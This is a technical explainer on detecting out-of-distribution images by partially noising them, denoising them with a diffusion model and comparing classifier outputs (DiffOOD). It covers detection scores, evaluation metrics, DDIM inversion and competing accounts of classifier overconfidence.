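# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by diffusion denoising and the change in classifier confidence

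## Classifier confidence, out-of-distribution inputs and diffusion models

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 60,000 small photographs, has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has to assign one of these classes to a photograph of a rickshaw, perhaps "horse", and it may do so with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying such inputs before anyone relies on the label, for instance in medical diagnosis or autonomous driving.

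One way to detect out-of-distribution images uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by removing noise. The detector adds a measured amount of random noise to the input image, and a diffusion model trained on the same kind of data as the classifier removes it. The classifier then processes both the original and denoised images. A large difference between its two outputs suggests that the original was unlike the training data.

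*Diffusion Denoising Process for Perceptron Bias in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Luping Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposed this method, which is named DiffOOD in their code repository. They posted the preprint in November 2022 and revised it in June 2023. They took the idea from water-quality monitoring, where a fixed sensor can survey a large body of water if something stirs it. The classifier corresponds to the sensor, and the diffusion model does the stirring. Earlier detectors had mostly relied on one kind of model, using either a classifier's outputs and internal features or a generative model's reconstruction of the input. DiffOOD uses the generative model to alter the picture and the classifier to measure the effect. In one of the paper's illustrations, denoising turns a rickshaw into a horse.

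### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (InD) if it comes from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the second version of a benchmark for OOD detectors, that even the field's founding papers had not formally defined OOD, and they supplied a definition. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the reference distribution has practically none. For example, pictures of cars are OOD for a dataset of labelled animals, because a car paired with its label never occurs there.

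Nobody can check such a condition directly on photographs, so benchmarks use class labels instead. An apple or a mountain is OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because neither is among the ten classes. A blurry photograph of a dog may look quite unlike the sharp ones in the training set, and in the strict statistical sense it comes from another distribution, but "dog" is still the right answer, so Zhang and colleagues count it as InD. They call the arrival of a new class a semantic shift, and a change in the style or quality of a known class a covariate shift. This convention suits a user who wants blurry dogs classified and new classes rejected, but it makes detection harder, because a detector has only the pixels as input and may react to blur as readily as to a new kind of object. When the benchmark counts covariate-shifted pictures as InD, all the approaches that Zhang and colleagues examined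 have serious trouble.

OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training classes. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), calls datasets near-OOD if they differ from the training data only in what they show, and far-OOD if they plainly differ in style as well. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs of objects. The far-OOD sets in version 1.5 contain handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenery (Places365). A photograph of a rickshaw would be near-OOD by this criterion because it differs from the training images only in the object it shows.

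These divisions take some manual work. Zhang and colleagues had to leave out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures and 1,305 Places365 pictures whose content overlapped with CIFAR's classes. They found no clean division by meaning for ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means little more than that a set was difficult for detectors in 2023.

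### Logits, softmax and energy

A classifier with K classes turns an image into K real numbers z₁, …, z_K, its logits, and the class with the largest logit is its prediction. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The oldest detectors use the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, as a measure of how familiar the input is. A second candidate is the maximum logit, which skips the conversion. A third combines all the logits into one number, the energy:

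E(z) = log Σ_i exp(z_i)

Energy is a smoothed version of the maximum logit. It is always larger, by at most log K, and the excess grows as the logits of other classes approach the maximum. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Weitang Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) brought the quantity into this field. It defines energy with a minus sign, as physicists do, so that energy is low for familiar inputs. E(z) as written above is the *negative* of that energy, so a high value suggests an InD input.

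A made-up example with two images and three classes (cat, dog and horse) shows how the measures can disagree. Each logit for the second image is 3 lower than the corresponding logit for the first.

| | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Softmax probabilities | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy E(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.84 | 4 | 4.17 |
| Second image | 1, −1, −2 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.84 | 1 | 1.17 |

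Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives both images the same 84% for "cat". The maximum logit and the energy reflect the logits' overall level, which is much lower for the second image. "Confidence" can mean either the largest softmax probability or the largest logit, and the example shows why the distinction matters. Luping Liu and colleagues mean the largest logit in their illustrations.

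The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy. Weitang Liu and colleagues use this identity to argue against softmax. Both the maximum logit and the energy tend to be higher for InD images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the signal that a detector needs. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number from SVHN maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which are too close to tell the images apart. Their values of E(z) were 11.19 and 7.11.

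Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel set the baseline with the maximum softmax probability. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, then divided all logits by a constant, the temperature T, before applying softmax, and found that temperatures as high as 1,000 could separate InD from OOD images far better. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), later studies attributed much of the benefit to the fact that a high temperature brings the score closer to the logits. For large T, the top softmax probability is indeed approximately (1/K)·(1 + (z_max − z_mean)/T), a linear function of the gap between the largest logit and the average one. Energy is still used as a detection score that needs no retraining of the classifier, and *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better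 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats it as established background.

ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, has a second component that alters the image, as DiffOOD later did. Before scoring an image, ODIN shifts every pixel value by a tiny fixed amount in whichever direction raises the top softmax probability. This tends to raise the probability more for InD images than for OOD ones, which widens the gap between them. ODIN scores only the altered image, whereas DiffOOD makes a much larger alteration and compares the classifier's response before and after it.

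### Scores, thresholds, AUROC and FPR@95

Any of these numbers can serve as a detection score. A detector needs only this score and a threshold. It accepts an input as InD if the score is above the threshold and flags it as OOD otherwise. A score that rises with unfamiliarity, such as the size of a change, must have its sign reversed first. The threshold sets a trade-off between missed OOD inputs and false alarms. Because different users will want different trade-offs, researchers report measures that do not depend on one arbitrary threshold.

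AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen InD image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. Suppose five InD images have the scores 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and four OOD images have the scores 5, 4, 2 and 1. This gives 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. The InD images with scores 9, 8, 7 and 6 score higher than all four OOD images, which accounts for 16 pairs, and the one with score 3 scores higher than two OOD images. The AUROC is therefore 18/20, or 90%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

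FPR@95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold lets through 95% of the InD images, so lower is better. With only five InD images, at least 95% means all five, so the threshold has to lie just below 3. The OOD images with scores 5 and 4 then pass as well, and FPR@95 is 2/4, or 50%. The detector accepts half of the OOD images despite a respectable AUROC of 90%, because one InD image has an unusually low score. A user who can tolerate rejecting that image could raise the threshold to just below 6 and accept no OOD images.

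Papers differ in which class they treat as positive. The convention above follows Liang and colleagues, who use InD. Zhang and colleagues use OOD, so their FPR@95 is the share of InD images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. On the nine scores above, a detector that catches all four OOD images also flags one of the five InD images, so FPR@95 is 20% under their convention, compared with 50% under Liang and colleagues'. AUROC is the same under both, so it is safer to compare across papers.

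FPR@95 and AUROC can rank two detectors differently. Weitang Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six OOD datasets and found that replacing the maximum softmax probability with energy cut the average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the house numbers of SVHN, FPR@95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6% while AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%, because energy did better near the threshold that FPR@95 uses but slightly worse over the whole range of thresholds.

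### How a diffusion model adds and removes noise

A diffusion model rests on a fixed recipe for ruining images. Over T = 1,000 steps (this T has nothing to do with the temperature above) the recipe shrinks the image slightly at each step and adds a little random noise. A number β_t between 0 and 1 controls how much noise step t adds. Nobody has to run the steps one by one, because their combined effect has a closed form. If x₀ is the original image and ε is Gaussian noise, that is, an independent draw from a normal distribution for every pixel value, then the noisy image at level t is

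x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β_s) over all steps s up to t. It starts at 1, where x_t is the image itself, and falls almost to 0 at t = 1,000, where x_t is almost entirely noise. When ᾱ_t is 0.64, for example, x_t is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise.

A neural network, written ε_θ, learns to undo this. Each training step takes a training image, picks a level t at random and mixes in noise by the formula. The network predicts the noise from x_t and t, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of the prediction. Training requires no class labels or OOD images.

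To denoise, one applies the network repeatedly. Each step has two parts. The first solves the forward formula for the image, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise, which gives a provisional estimate of the clean picture:

x̃₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

At high noise levels this estimate is poor, typically a blur. The second part therefore does not stop there but mixes noise back in, at a slightly lower level t − δ:

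x_{t−δ} = √ᾱ_{t−δ} · x̃₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−δ} − σ_t²) · ε_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t · (fresh noise)

The next step starts from x_{t−δ}, and so on down to level 0. Ordinary image generation begins at t = 1,000 with pure noise. The process can also begin at an intermediate level with a noisy version of a real picture, and DiffOOD depends on this. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, Zhenzhen Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe denoising as a process that gradually moves a noisy image closer to the training data. They also use denoising to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but their detector is different.

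The parameter σ_t sets how much random noise each denoising step adds. In denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPM), which Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2020, every step adds fresh noise, so two runs from the same x_t end in different pictures. For single steps (δ = 1), the variance σ_t² of this noise is β_t · (1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) / (1 − ᾱ_t). Denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM), from Jiaming Song, Chenlin Meng and Stefano Ermon, set σ_t to zero, which makes denoising deterministic. One can then run it approximately in reverse, from a picture to the noise that would generate it. DDIM also tolerates larger steps, and the example command in the code of Luping Liu and colleagues uses it with 50 steps instead of 1,000. Even with DDIM, a detector that noises and denoises the same picture twice will get two different results, because the noise ε added at the start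 is random. The example command therefore makes four denoised versions of each input.

A diffusion model can also take a class as an additional input, so that it removes noise in the direction of, say, a horse. The usual technique is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Tim Salimans proposed in 2021. During training the network sometimes receives the class label c and sometimes does not, and so learns to predict noise in both situations. Denoising then combines the two predictions:

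ε̄ = (1 + ω) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ω · ε_θ(x_t, t)

The guidance weight ω controls how strongly the label influences the generated image. At ω = 0, the formula uses only the prediction made with the label. At ω = 2, it takes three times that prediction and subtracts twice the one made without the label, which amplifies the label's effect. Larger weights produce more realistic but less varied images. The true class of a new input is unknown, so Luping Liu and colleagues use the classifier's prediction as the label. If the classifier labels the rickshaw a horse, the diffusion model also receives the label "horse".

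## Why a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input

Classifiers are often overconfident, meaning that they give OOD inputs high confidence. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 ImageNet classifiers with detection scores computed from the logits, including the maximum softmax probability and the energy. Thresholds that accepted 95% of the InD images also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images on average. Luping Liu and colleagues attribute overconfidence to information that the classifier ignores. A competing explanation attributes it to how a network's outputs grow as inputs get farther from the training data.

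### The perceptron bias assumption

Luping Liu and colleagues define perceptron bias as the problem that "a fixed discriminator model focuses only on certain features of the input". The discriminator model is the classifier, and "fixed" means it has finished training. They give two reasons to expect this bias, one from the network's architecture and one from its training.

A classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input partly because its architecture compresses the image. Convolutional layers respond to small local patterns, and pooling layers merge neighbouring responses into one. The classifier reduces the 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to ten logits, so it has to discard most of what distinguishes one image from another.

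Training rewards a classifier only for telling its classes apart. Cats and dogs both have eyes, so a classifier of cats and dogs can ignore eyes, even though they would help to tell an animal from a rickshaw. Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a network trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. The network did not need features that separate cats from dogs, and its features for pictures of dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. A detector that measured distance from the training classes in feature space reached an AUROC of 53.7% on the dogs, barely better than guessing.

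If the training argument is right, a classifier with more classes to separate should retain more features and be a better detector. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) came close to testing this in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. They chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as novel, then trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. For both networks, the detection score was the largest of the ten known-class logits. The AUROC was 75.7% for the first network and 88.6% for the second. But the second network also had nine times as many training images, so the extra classes may not explain all of the improvement.

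Architecture cannot be the whole explanation. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ImageNet classifiers that all used the ResNet-50 architecture and differed only in their training. Average detection performance improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the standard model's level, then declined slightly among models with more elaborate training. Some of the newer training methods compressed the features and increased the overlap between InD and OOD images. Convolution and pooling were the same in every model, so they cannot account for these differences, though they may still limit what all 56 models retain.

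### A classifier behind a mask

Luping Liu and colleagues illustrate perceptron bias with a toy detector that is meant to accept nearly blank pictures and reject all others. The detector receives only the parts of the picture inside a mask, which is a fixed set of small patches. It correctly rejects a picture with marks inside the patches, but it accepts a picture with marks only between them, because everything it receives is blank.

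Shifting the picture's contents sideways can expose these marks by moving them into the patches. Averaging the brightness of a marked region and spreading the result over the whole picture also works, because some grey reaches the patches. A blank picture stays blank under both operations. The paper adds a third operation, in which a generative model rebuilds a damaged picture. Partial noising and denoising is meant to play this role on real photographs.

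The formal version starts with the set U of all possible inputs and the set W of inputs that are truly InD. A detector f returns 1 for the inputs it accepts, so its accepted set is f⁻¹(1). A perfect detector would have f⁻¹(1) = W. The flawed detector accepts all of W and some other inputs as well. Instead of changing f, one looks for operators g_i that turn an input into another input, and accepts x only if f accepts every g_i(x). The operators have to satisfy

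W ⊂ ⋂_i (f∘g_i)⁻¹(1) ⊂ f⁻¹(1)

The left-hand inclusion means that every InD input passes the combined test, and the right-hand one means that this test is at least as strict as the original. The aim is to make the intersection in the middle as small as possible, ideally equal to W.

The proof replaces the picture with a one-dimensional strip, described by a continuous function r on the interval [0, 1], where r(x) is the deviation from blank at position x. The strip is InD if |r(x)| ≤ σ everywhere, for some small tolerance σ. The mask is S = [0, 0.25] ∪ [0.5, 0.75], and f accepts the strip if |r(x)| ≤ σ on S. (The published proof treats strips that are exactly blank on S, but the argument is the same with a tolerance.) Suppose σ = 0.1 and r is zero except for a bump between 0.25 and 0.5 that peaks at r(0.375) = 1. The bump lies outside the mask, so f wrongly accepts the strip.

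We now use two operators, one that leaves the strip unchanged and one that shifts it by 0.25, so that the new value at x is r(x + 0.25).

1. If f accepts the original strip, |r| ≤ σ on [0, 0.25] and [0.5, 0.75].
2. If f accepts the shifted strip, |r| ≤ σ on [0.25, 0.5] and [0.75, 1], because these are the parts that the shift brings into the mask.
3. The four intervals cover [0, 1], so a strip that passes both tests is InD.

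Conversely, every InD strip passes both tests, so the intersection of the accepted sets is exactly W. The bump fails the second test because the shifted strip has the value 1 at x = 0.125, which is inside the mask. Luping Liu and colleagues also include a shift by −0.25, and their proof swaps the signs of the two shifts, but neither affects the conclusion. The extra shift is unnecessary because it brings in [0.25, 0.5] again and a stretch beyond the strip's left edge.

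The mixing operator g_{a,b} replaces the whole strip with a constant, the average of r over [a, b]. If r exceeds σ at some point x₀, then by continuity it exceeds σ on a small interval containing x₀, and so does its average over that interval. The constant strip has this value everywhere, including inside the mask, so f rejects it. The same reasoning applies to values below −σ. The argument needs the averages over all intervals because a hidden bump of height 1 and an equally wide hidden dip of depth 1 would cancel in the average over the whole strip. Mixing works with any mask that leaves something visible, whereas shifts have to suit the mask. If the mask were only [0, 0.25], the two operators above would leave the right half of the strip unexamined.

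The proof covers moving and mixing but not diffusion denoising, for which Luping Liu and colleagues offer only illustrations and experiments. The two operators it covers also do not work for photographs. Mixing would average a photograph of a dog into a uniform patch of colour with no dog in it, which would violate the requirement that InD inputs remain accepted. Moving would preserve the dog, but a photo classifier's "mask" covers features such as eyes, not fixed positions, so shifting the eyes to the left would not make the classifier use them.

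### What the assumption leaves open

The definition of perceptron bias is loose enough to fit almost any classifier. Reducing 3,072 numbers to ten always discards something, even in a classifier that is never overconfident, and the definition gives no way to measure how much a classifier ignores or to tell which features matter. Ignored features also explain only why a classifier does not react to the strange parts of an image, not why one of its logits is high. For that, the image must also contain something the classifier uses. Luping Liu and colleagues give the example of a furry toy that a classifier labels as a cat. The toy has only a few cat-like features, but the classifier relies on them.

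Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis holds that the maximum logit works as a detection score mainly because novel objects lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images of the other four classes activated only about six. The hypothesis also implies that the score can miss a novel object beside a familiar one, because the familiar object would activate all the usual features and keep the maximum logit high. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) likewise attributes consistent misses to novel features that a pretrained network captures poorly.

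Perceptron bias also blurs the difference between information the network has lost and information it retains but does not use. To separate the two, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish the features of InD images from those of OOD images, using examples of both, which a real detector would not have. On a difficult near-OOD set for ImageNet, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect, even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. They treat that shortfall as lost information. But the features also contained much unused information. When they picked the most useful feature directions for a given OOD set, the AUROC of a distance-based detector rose by more than ten points on average, though directions that helped with one OOD set could hurt with others.

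Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, propose that small learned weights are partly responsible for this confidence, because they suppress features that would help to recognise unknown classes. Their detector uses the features both before and after this suppression, and they report significantly better results than earlier methods. If the information survives inside the network, a detector may be able to recover it without altering the image, so the case for DiffOOD is stronger when that information has been lost.

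Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing, on a benchmark whose out-of-distribution set included one of the classifier's own training classes. Correcting the error raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

### Confidence that grows far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the rival account. Many classifiers are ReLU networks, whose internal units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where each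 logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1. For example, if a classifier has two logits that differ by 0.5α, the larger one has a softmax probability of 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10.

Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every starting point x, under a mild condition on the network's weights. They also tested it on random noise, and found that multiplying the noise by 8.1 was typically enough to make a CIFAR-10 classifier 99.9% confident. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled up. But when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into the permitted range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images.

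On this account, overconfident inputs should produce unusually large activations in the network's last layers. The perceptron-bias account doesn't require this, because an OOD image can get a confident prediction just by resembling a training class in the features that the classifier uses. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that final-layer activations tend to be smaller for OOD images than for InD ones, which agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's counts. Pearce et al. argue that two-dimensional illustrations have misled people, because the obvious way to create an outlier in two dimensions is to magnify a training point, and unfamiliar photographs don't differ from familiar ones in that way.

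Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much each mechanism contributes. They trained classifiers on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD data. They compared two detection scores, one based on the softmax probabilities and the other on how common an image's final-layer features were in the training data. The second score can detect an input with strange features even when softmax confidence is high, so they attributed its advantage to extrapolation, the growth of confidence beyond the training data. They attributed its remaining shortfall from a perfect AUROC to feature overlap, in which an OOD image and an InD image have nearly the same final-layer features.

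| Training data | AUROC points lost to extrapolation | AUROC points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for CIFAR-10's feature overlap, but its AUROC of 89.3% implies 10.7.) Extrapolation causes more of the loss on the simple greyscale images of digits and clothing, and overlap causes more on the three datasets of colour photographs. The division is approximate, because the extrapolation column includes losses from ambiguous InD images and any weakness in the model of common features inflates the overlap column. Even so, perceptron bias would produce overlap, which is the larger problem on the kind of images that DiffOOD targets.

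Hein and colleagues separated the two mechanisms in another way, by training a CIFAR-10 classifier to have low confidence on noise images and on the variations of them that most raised its confidence. Its average top softmax probability fell from 0.825 to 0.100 on noise and from 0.800 to 0.263 on the house numbers of SVHN, but stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10. Reducing confidence far from the training data therefore did not reduce it on near-OOD photographs, which makes sense if their features overlap with those of the training classes. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes the same pattern as a "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to confuse new classes with very similar training classes, with high confidence.

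Good detection results for DiffOOD would not by themselves confirm perceptron bias. Denoising might lower the classifier's confidence by replacing the few features that misled it, or by moving a distant input back towards the training data, where the logits are less extreme. Comparing OOD images that have the same initial confidence but final-layer activations of different sizes could help distinguish these explanations. Confidence should fall mostly for images with unusually large activations if extrapolation is responsible, but also for images with ordinary activations if the classifier relied on a few misleading features.

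## Partial noising and denoising as a controlled change to the input

If a classifier ignores some features of an image, a detector can expose them only by changing the image, and the change must leave a cat recognisable as a cat. DiffOOD controls the size of the change through the noise level t. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, x, and t = 300, the procedure is:

1. Draw Gaussian noise ε and mix it with the photograph: x₃₀₀ = √ᾱ₃₀₀ · x + √(1 − ᾱ₃₀₀) · ε.
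2. Run the denoising steps from level 300 down to level 0, which gives the denoised counterpart x̂.
3. Run the classifier on both x and x̂.

How much of the photograph survives the first step depends on ᾱ_t. Luping Liu and colleagues do not state their noise schedule, but their CIFAR models follow the DDPM design, which usually raises β_t linearly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Multiplying the factors (1 − β_s) gives these values:

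| Noise level t | ᾱ_t | Weight of the image, √ᾱ_t | Weight of the noise, √(1 − ᾱ_t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 600 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

Noise already outweighs the image at t = 300. At t = 600 the image contributes only about 3% of the variance, if its pixel values have unit variance, but its coarse structure can still be detectable. Averaging over a patch of 8 × 8 pixels divides the standard deviation of the noise by eight, from 0.99 to 0.12, but leaves the weight of a uniformly bright patch at 0.16. A diffusion model can therefore still detect a large bright area at this noise level, but not fine detail such as a whisker.

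These figures apply only to the CIFAR models. For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues use a latent diffusion model, which adds noise to a compressed version of the image and uses a different noise schedule, so the same t removes a different amount of information.

### Interpolating between two images

Liu and colleagues argue that partial noising and denoising is an "asymmetric interpolation" between two images. Suppose the first image x₁ shows a cat and the second image x₂ shows a car. Running deterministic denoising in reverse on the car gives the noise ε₂ from which the diffusion model would generate it. One then mixes the cat with this noise instead of a random draw,

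x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₁ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε₂

and denoises from t to 0. At t = 0 the output is the cat. At t = 1,000 almost nothing of the cat is left in the mixture, and denoising turns ε₂ back into the car. Between these extremes, the output changes gradually from one picture to the other.

An older, symmetric method converts both images into noise, blends the two noises and denoises the blend from level 1,000. The asymmetric version preserves the cat better because it mixes in the cat as an image rather than as noise.

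The interpolation has an exact formula in the artificial case where the training data come from a standard normal distribution. Mixing such data with Gaussian noise in the proportions above gives another standard normal distribution, so deterministic denoising with very small steps leaves x_t unchanged. The noise that generates x₂ is then x₂ itself, and the output is √ᾱ_t · x₁ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · x₂, or 0.63x₁ + 0.78x₂ at t = 300. With photographs, this formula would give a double exposure, and the denoising steps have to turn the mixture into a plausible picture. Liu and colleagues' argument determines only the two ends of the interpolation, and they rely on example images for what lies between.

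DiffOOD normally adds random noise instead of choosing a second image. But deterministic denoising would turn any noise into some image, so drawing ε at random amounts to choosing x₂ at random from the images the diffusion model can generate. If x is InD, the interpolation starts and ends with InD images, and the hope is that everything between them is InD too. If x is OOD, the interpolation leads from x to an InD image.

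### Why inversion is only approximate

Finding the noise for a particular x₂ requires invertible denoising, which rules out DDPM because its steps are random. DDIM is deterministic, but it can only be reversed approximately. A DDIM step from x_t to x_{t−δ} uses the noise prediction at x_t. The reverse step would need the same prediction, but x_t is not yet known, so DDIM inversion uses the prediction at x_{t−δ} instead. *FreeInv* (2025) attributes the reconstruction error at each step to the mismatch between these two predictions.

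Small errors of this kind add up. Suppose each denoising step reduces a number by 10%, so that 1 becomes 0.9. The reverse step should add 0.1, but it adds 10% of 0.9, which gives only 0.99. After 50 such steps in each direction, the number has fallen to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. With 100 steps of 5% each, it falls only to about 0.78. *Schedule Your Edit* (2024) likewise reports that errors in DDIM inversion grow with fewer steps or higher noise levels.

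DDIM is a first-order method, so each step uses only the latest noise prediction. Higher-order methods also use the trend in the predictions. For example, the pseudo numerical method that Liu and colleagues tested combines the last four predictions with weights of 55/24, −59/24, 37/24 and −9/24, which add up to 1. They compared the reconstruction errors of several methods and found that higher-order ones were easier to invert. Replacing one method's adaptive steps with fixed ones also reduced the error, which they attribute to noising and denoising then visiting the same noise levels. Other researchers have since designed samplers that can be inverted exactly, including *EDICT* (2022) and *Exact Diffusion Inversion via Bi-directional Integration Approximation* (2023).

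Inversion error matters more for the interpolation argument than for the detector. DiffOOD can add random noise to the input and denoise the result without inverting anything, and x₂ can be whatever image the model would generate from that noise. Accurate inversion is needed only to choose x₂ in advance.

### Conditioning on the predicted class

One reason to choose x₂ would be to keep an InD image in its class. If x shows a cat and the random noise happens to correspond to a truck, the interpolation leads from cat to truck. A CIFAR-10 classifier is trained on both classes, but its logits would change greatly, and the detector would wrongly flag the cat as OOD. Liu and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to invert the training image most similar to x and use the resulting noise, so that x₂ is probably another cat. The second, which they adopt, is class-conditional denoising. A diffusion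 model given the label "cat" should turn any noise into a cat, so no search for a suitable x₂ is needed.

The label has to come from the classifier, which may be wrong. The CIFAR-100 classifier of Liu and colleagues is correct on only 78% of test images, so about one InD image in five would receive the wrong label. Denoising then makes such an image look more like the wrong class, and the detector may flag it as OOD. For an OOD image, every available label is wrong, and the mismatch between image and label helps detection.

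Conditioning also weakens the claim that the process is invertible. *EDICT* notes that DDIM inversion is largely accurate for unconditional models, but the extra term in classifier-free guidance is inconsistent from one step to the next. Earlier methods could invert real photographs reliably only with a much lower guidance weight. Liu and colleagues found that larger guidance weights improved detection, so their detector works best at the settings where it is least accurate to describe the process as an invertible interpolation.

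### How much noise to add

At t = 0, x̂ equals x, so the detector gets no information. With a little noise, denoising restores nearly the same image, whether or not it is OOD. With too much noise, the diffusion model must generate most of the image, and an InD image may change as much as an OOD one. Useful noise levels lie between these extremes, and studies of the noise level at which an image loses its class can help locate them.

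In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) applied partial noising and denoising, which physicists call a forward-backward experiment, to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. They used a diffusion model without class labels, then compared a classifier's activations for the original and denoised images, layer by layer. The similarity of the logits fell sharply around t = 500, halfway through the full noise schedule, which indicates a change of class. Activations in the early layers, which respond to small local features, began to change at lower noise levels but changed smoothly. Beyond the transition, the two images were most alike in these layers. One leopard photograph produced both a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears and a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots.

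To explain the sudden change, they studied artificial data with a tree structure. A class label produces two symbols, each of these produces two more, and so on for ten levels. There are 32 symbols, and each can produce eight different pairs, so only 256 of the 1,024 conceivable pairs ever occur. This redundancy makes it possible to correct a corrupted symbol from its neighbour. Let p be the average probability that an ideal denoiser assigns to the correct symbol at one level. For these settings, the formula of Sclocchi and colleagues for the next level up becomes approximately

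p′ = (0.007 + 0.993p²) / (0.25 + 0.75p²)

If noise leaves p at 0.35 on the lowest level, repeated application raises it to 0.97 at the class label. If p starts at 0.25, it falls to 0.03, which is chance level for 32 classes. The threshold is near 0.29, so a small increase in noise can destroy the class while hardly affecting the recovery of individual symbols. Photographs have a more complex structure, but the model reproduces both the sudden loss of class and the smooth loss of detail.

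In a follow-up study, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues examined which parts of the data change together. In the tree model, these blocks are largest at the class transition, and experiments with text and images agreed qualitatively. Favero's thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), used 344 starting images, each denoised 128 times, and found this peak at 60 to 70% of the full schedule. The logits drop somewhat earlier, at 50%, so the transition has no exact location that one could copy to another detector. Because the blocks are large near the transition, two runs from the same image can differ greatly there, which is a reason to average over several runs.

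For a diffusion model without class labels, these experiments suggest using a t somewhat below the transition, so that InD images keep their class but their details change enough to test the classifier. A class label allows more noise because it supplies class information that the noise has destroyed. Liu and colleagues got their best ImageNet results at t = 600, which is in the range where unlabelled denoising changed the class. The two diffusion models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the label is probably a large part of why InD images keep their class at that noise level.

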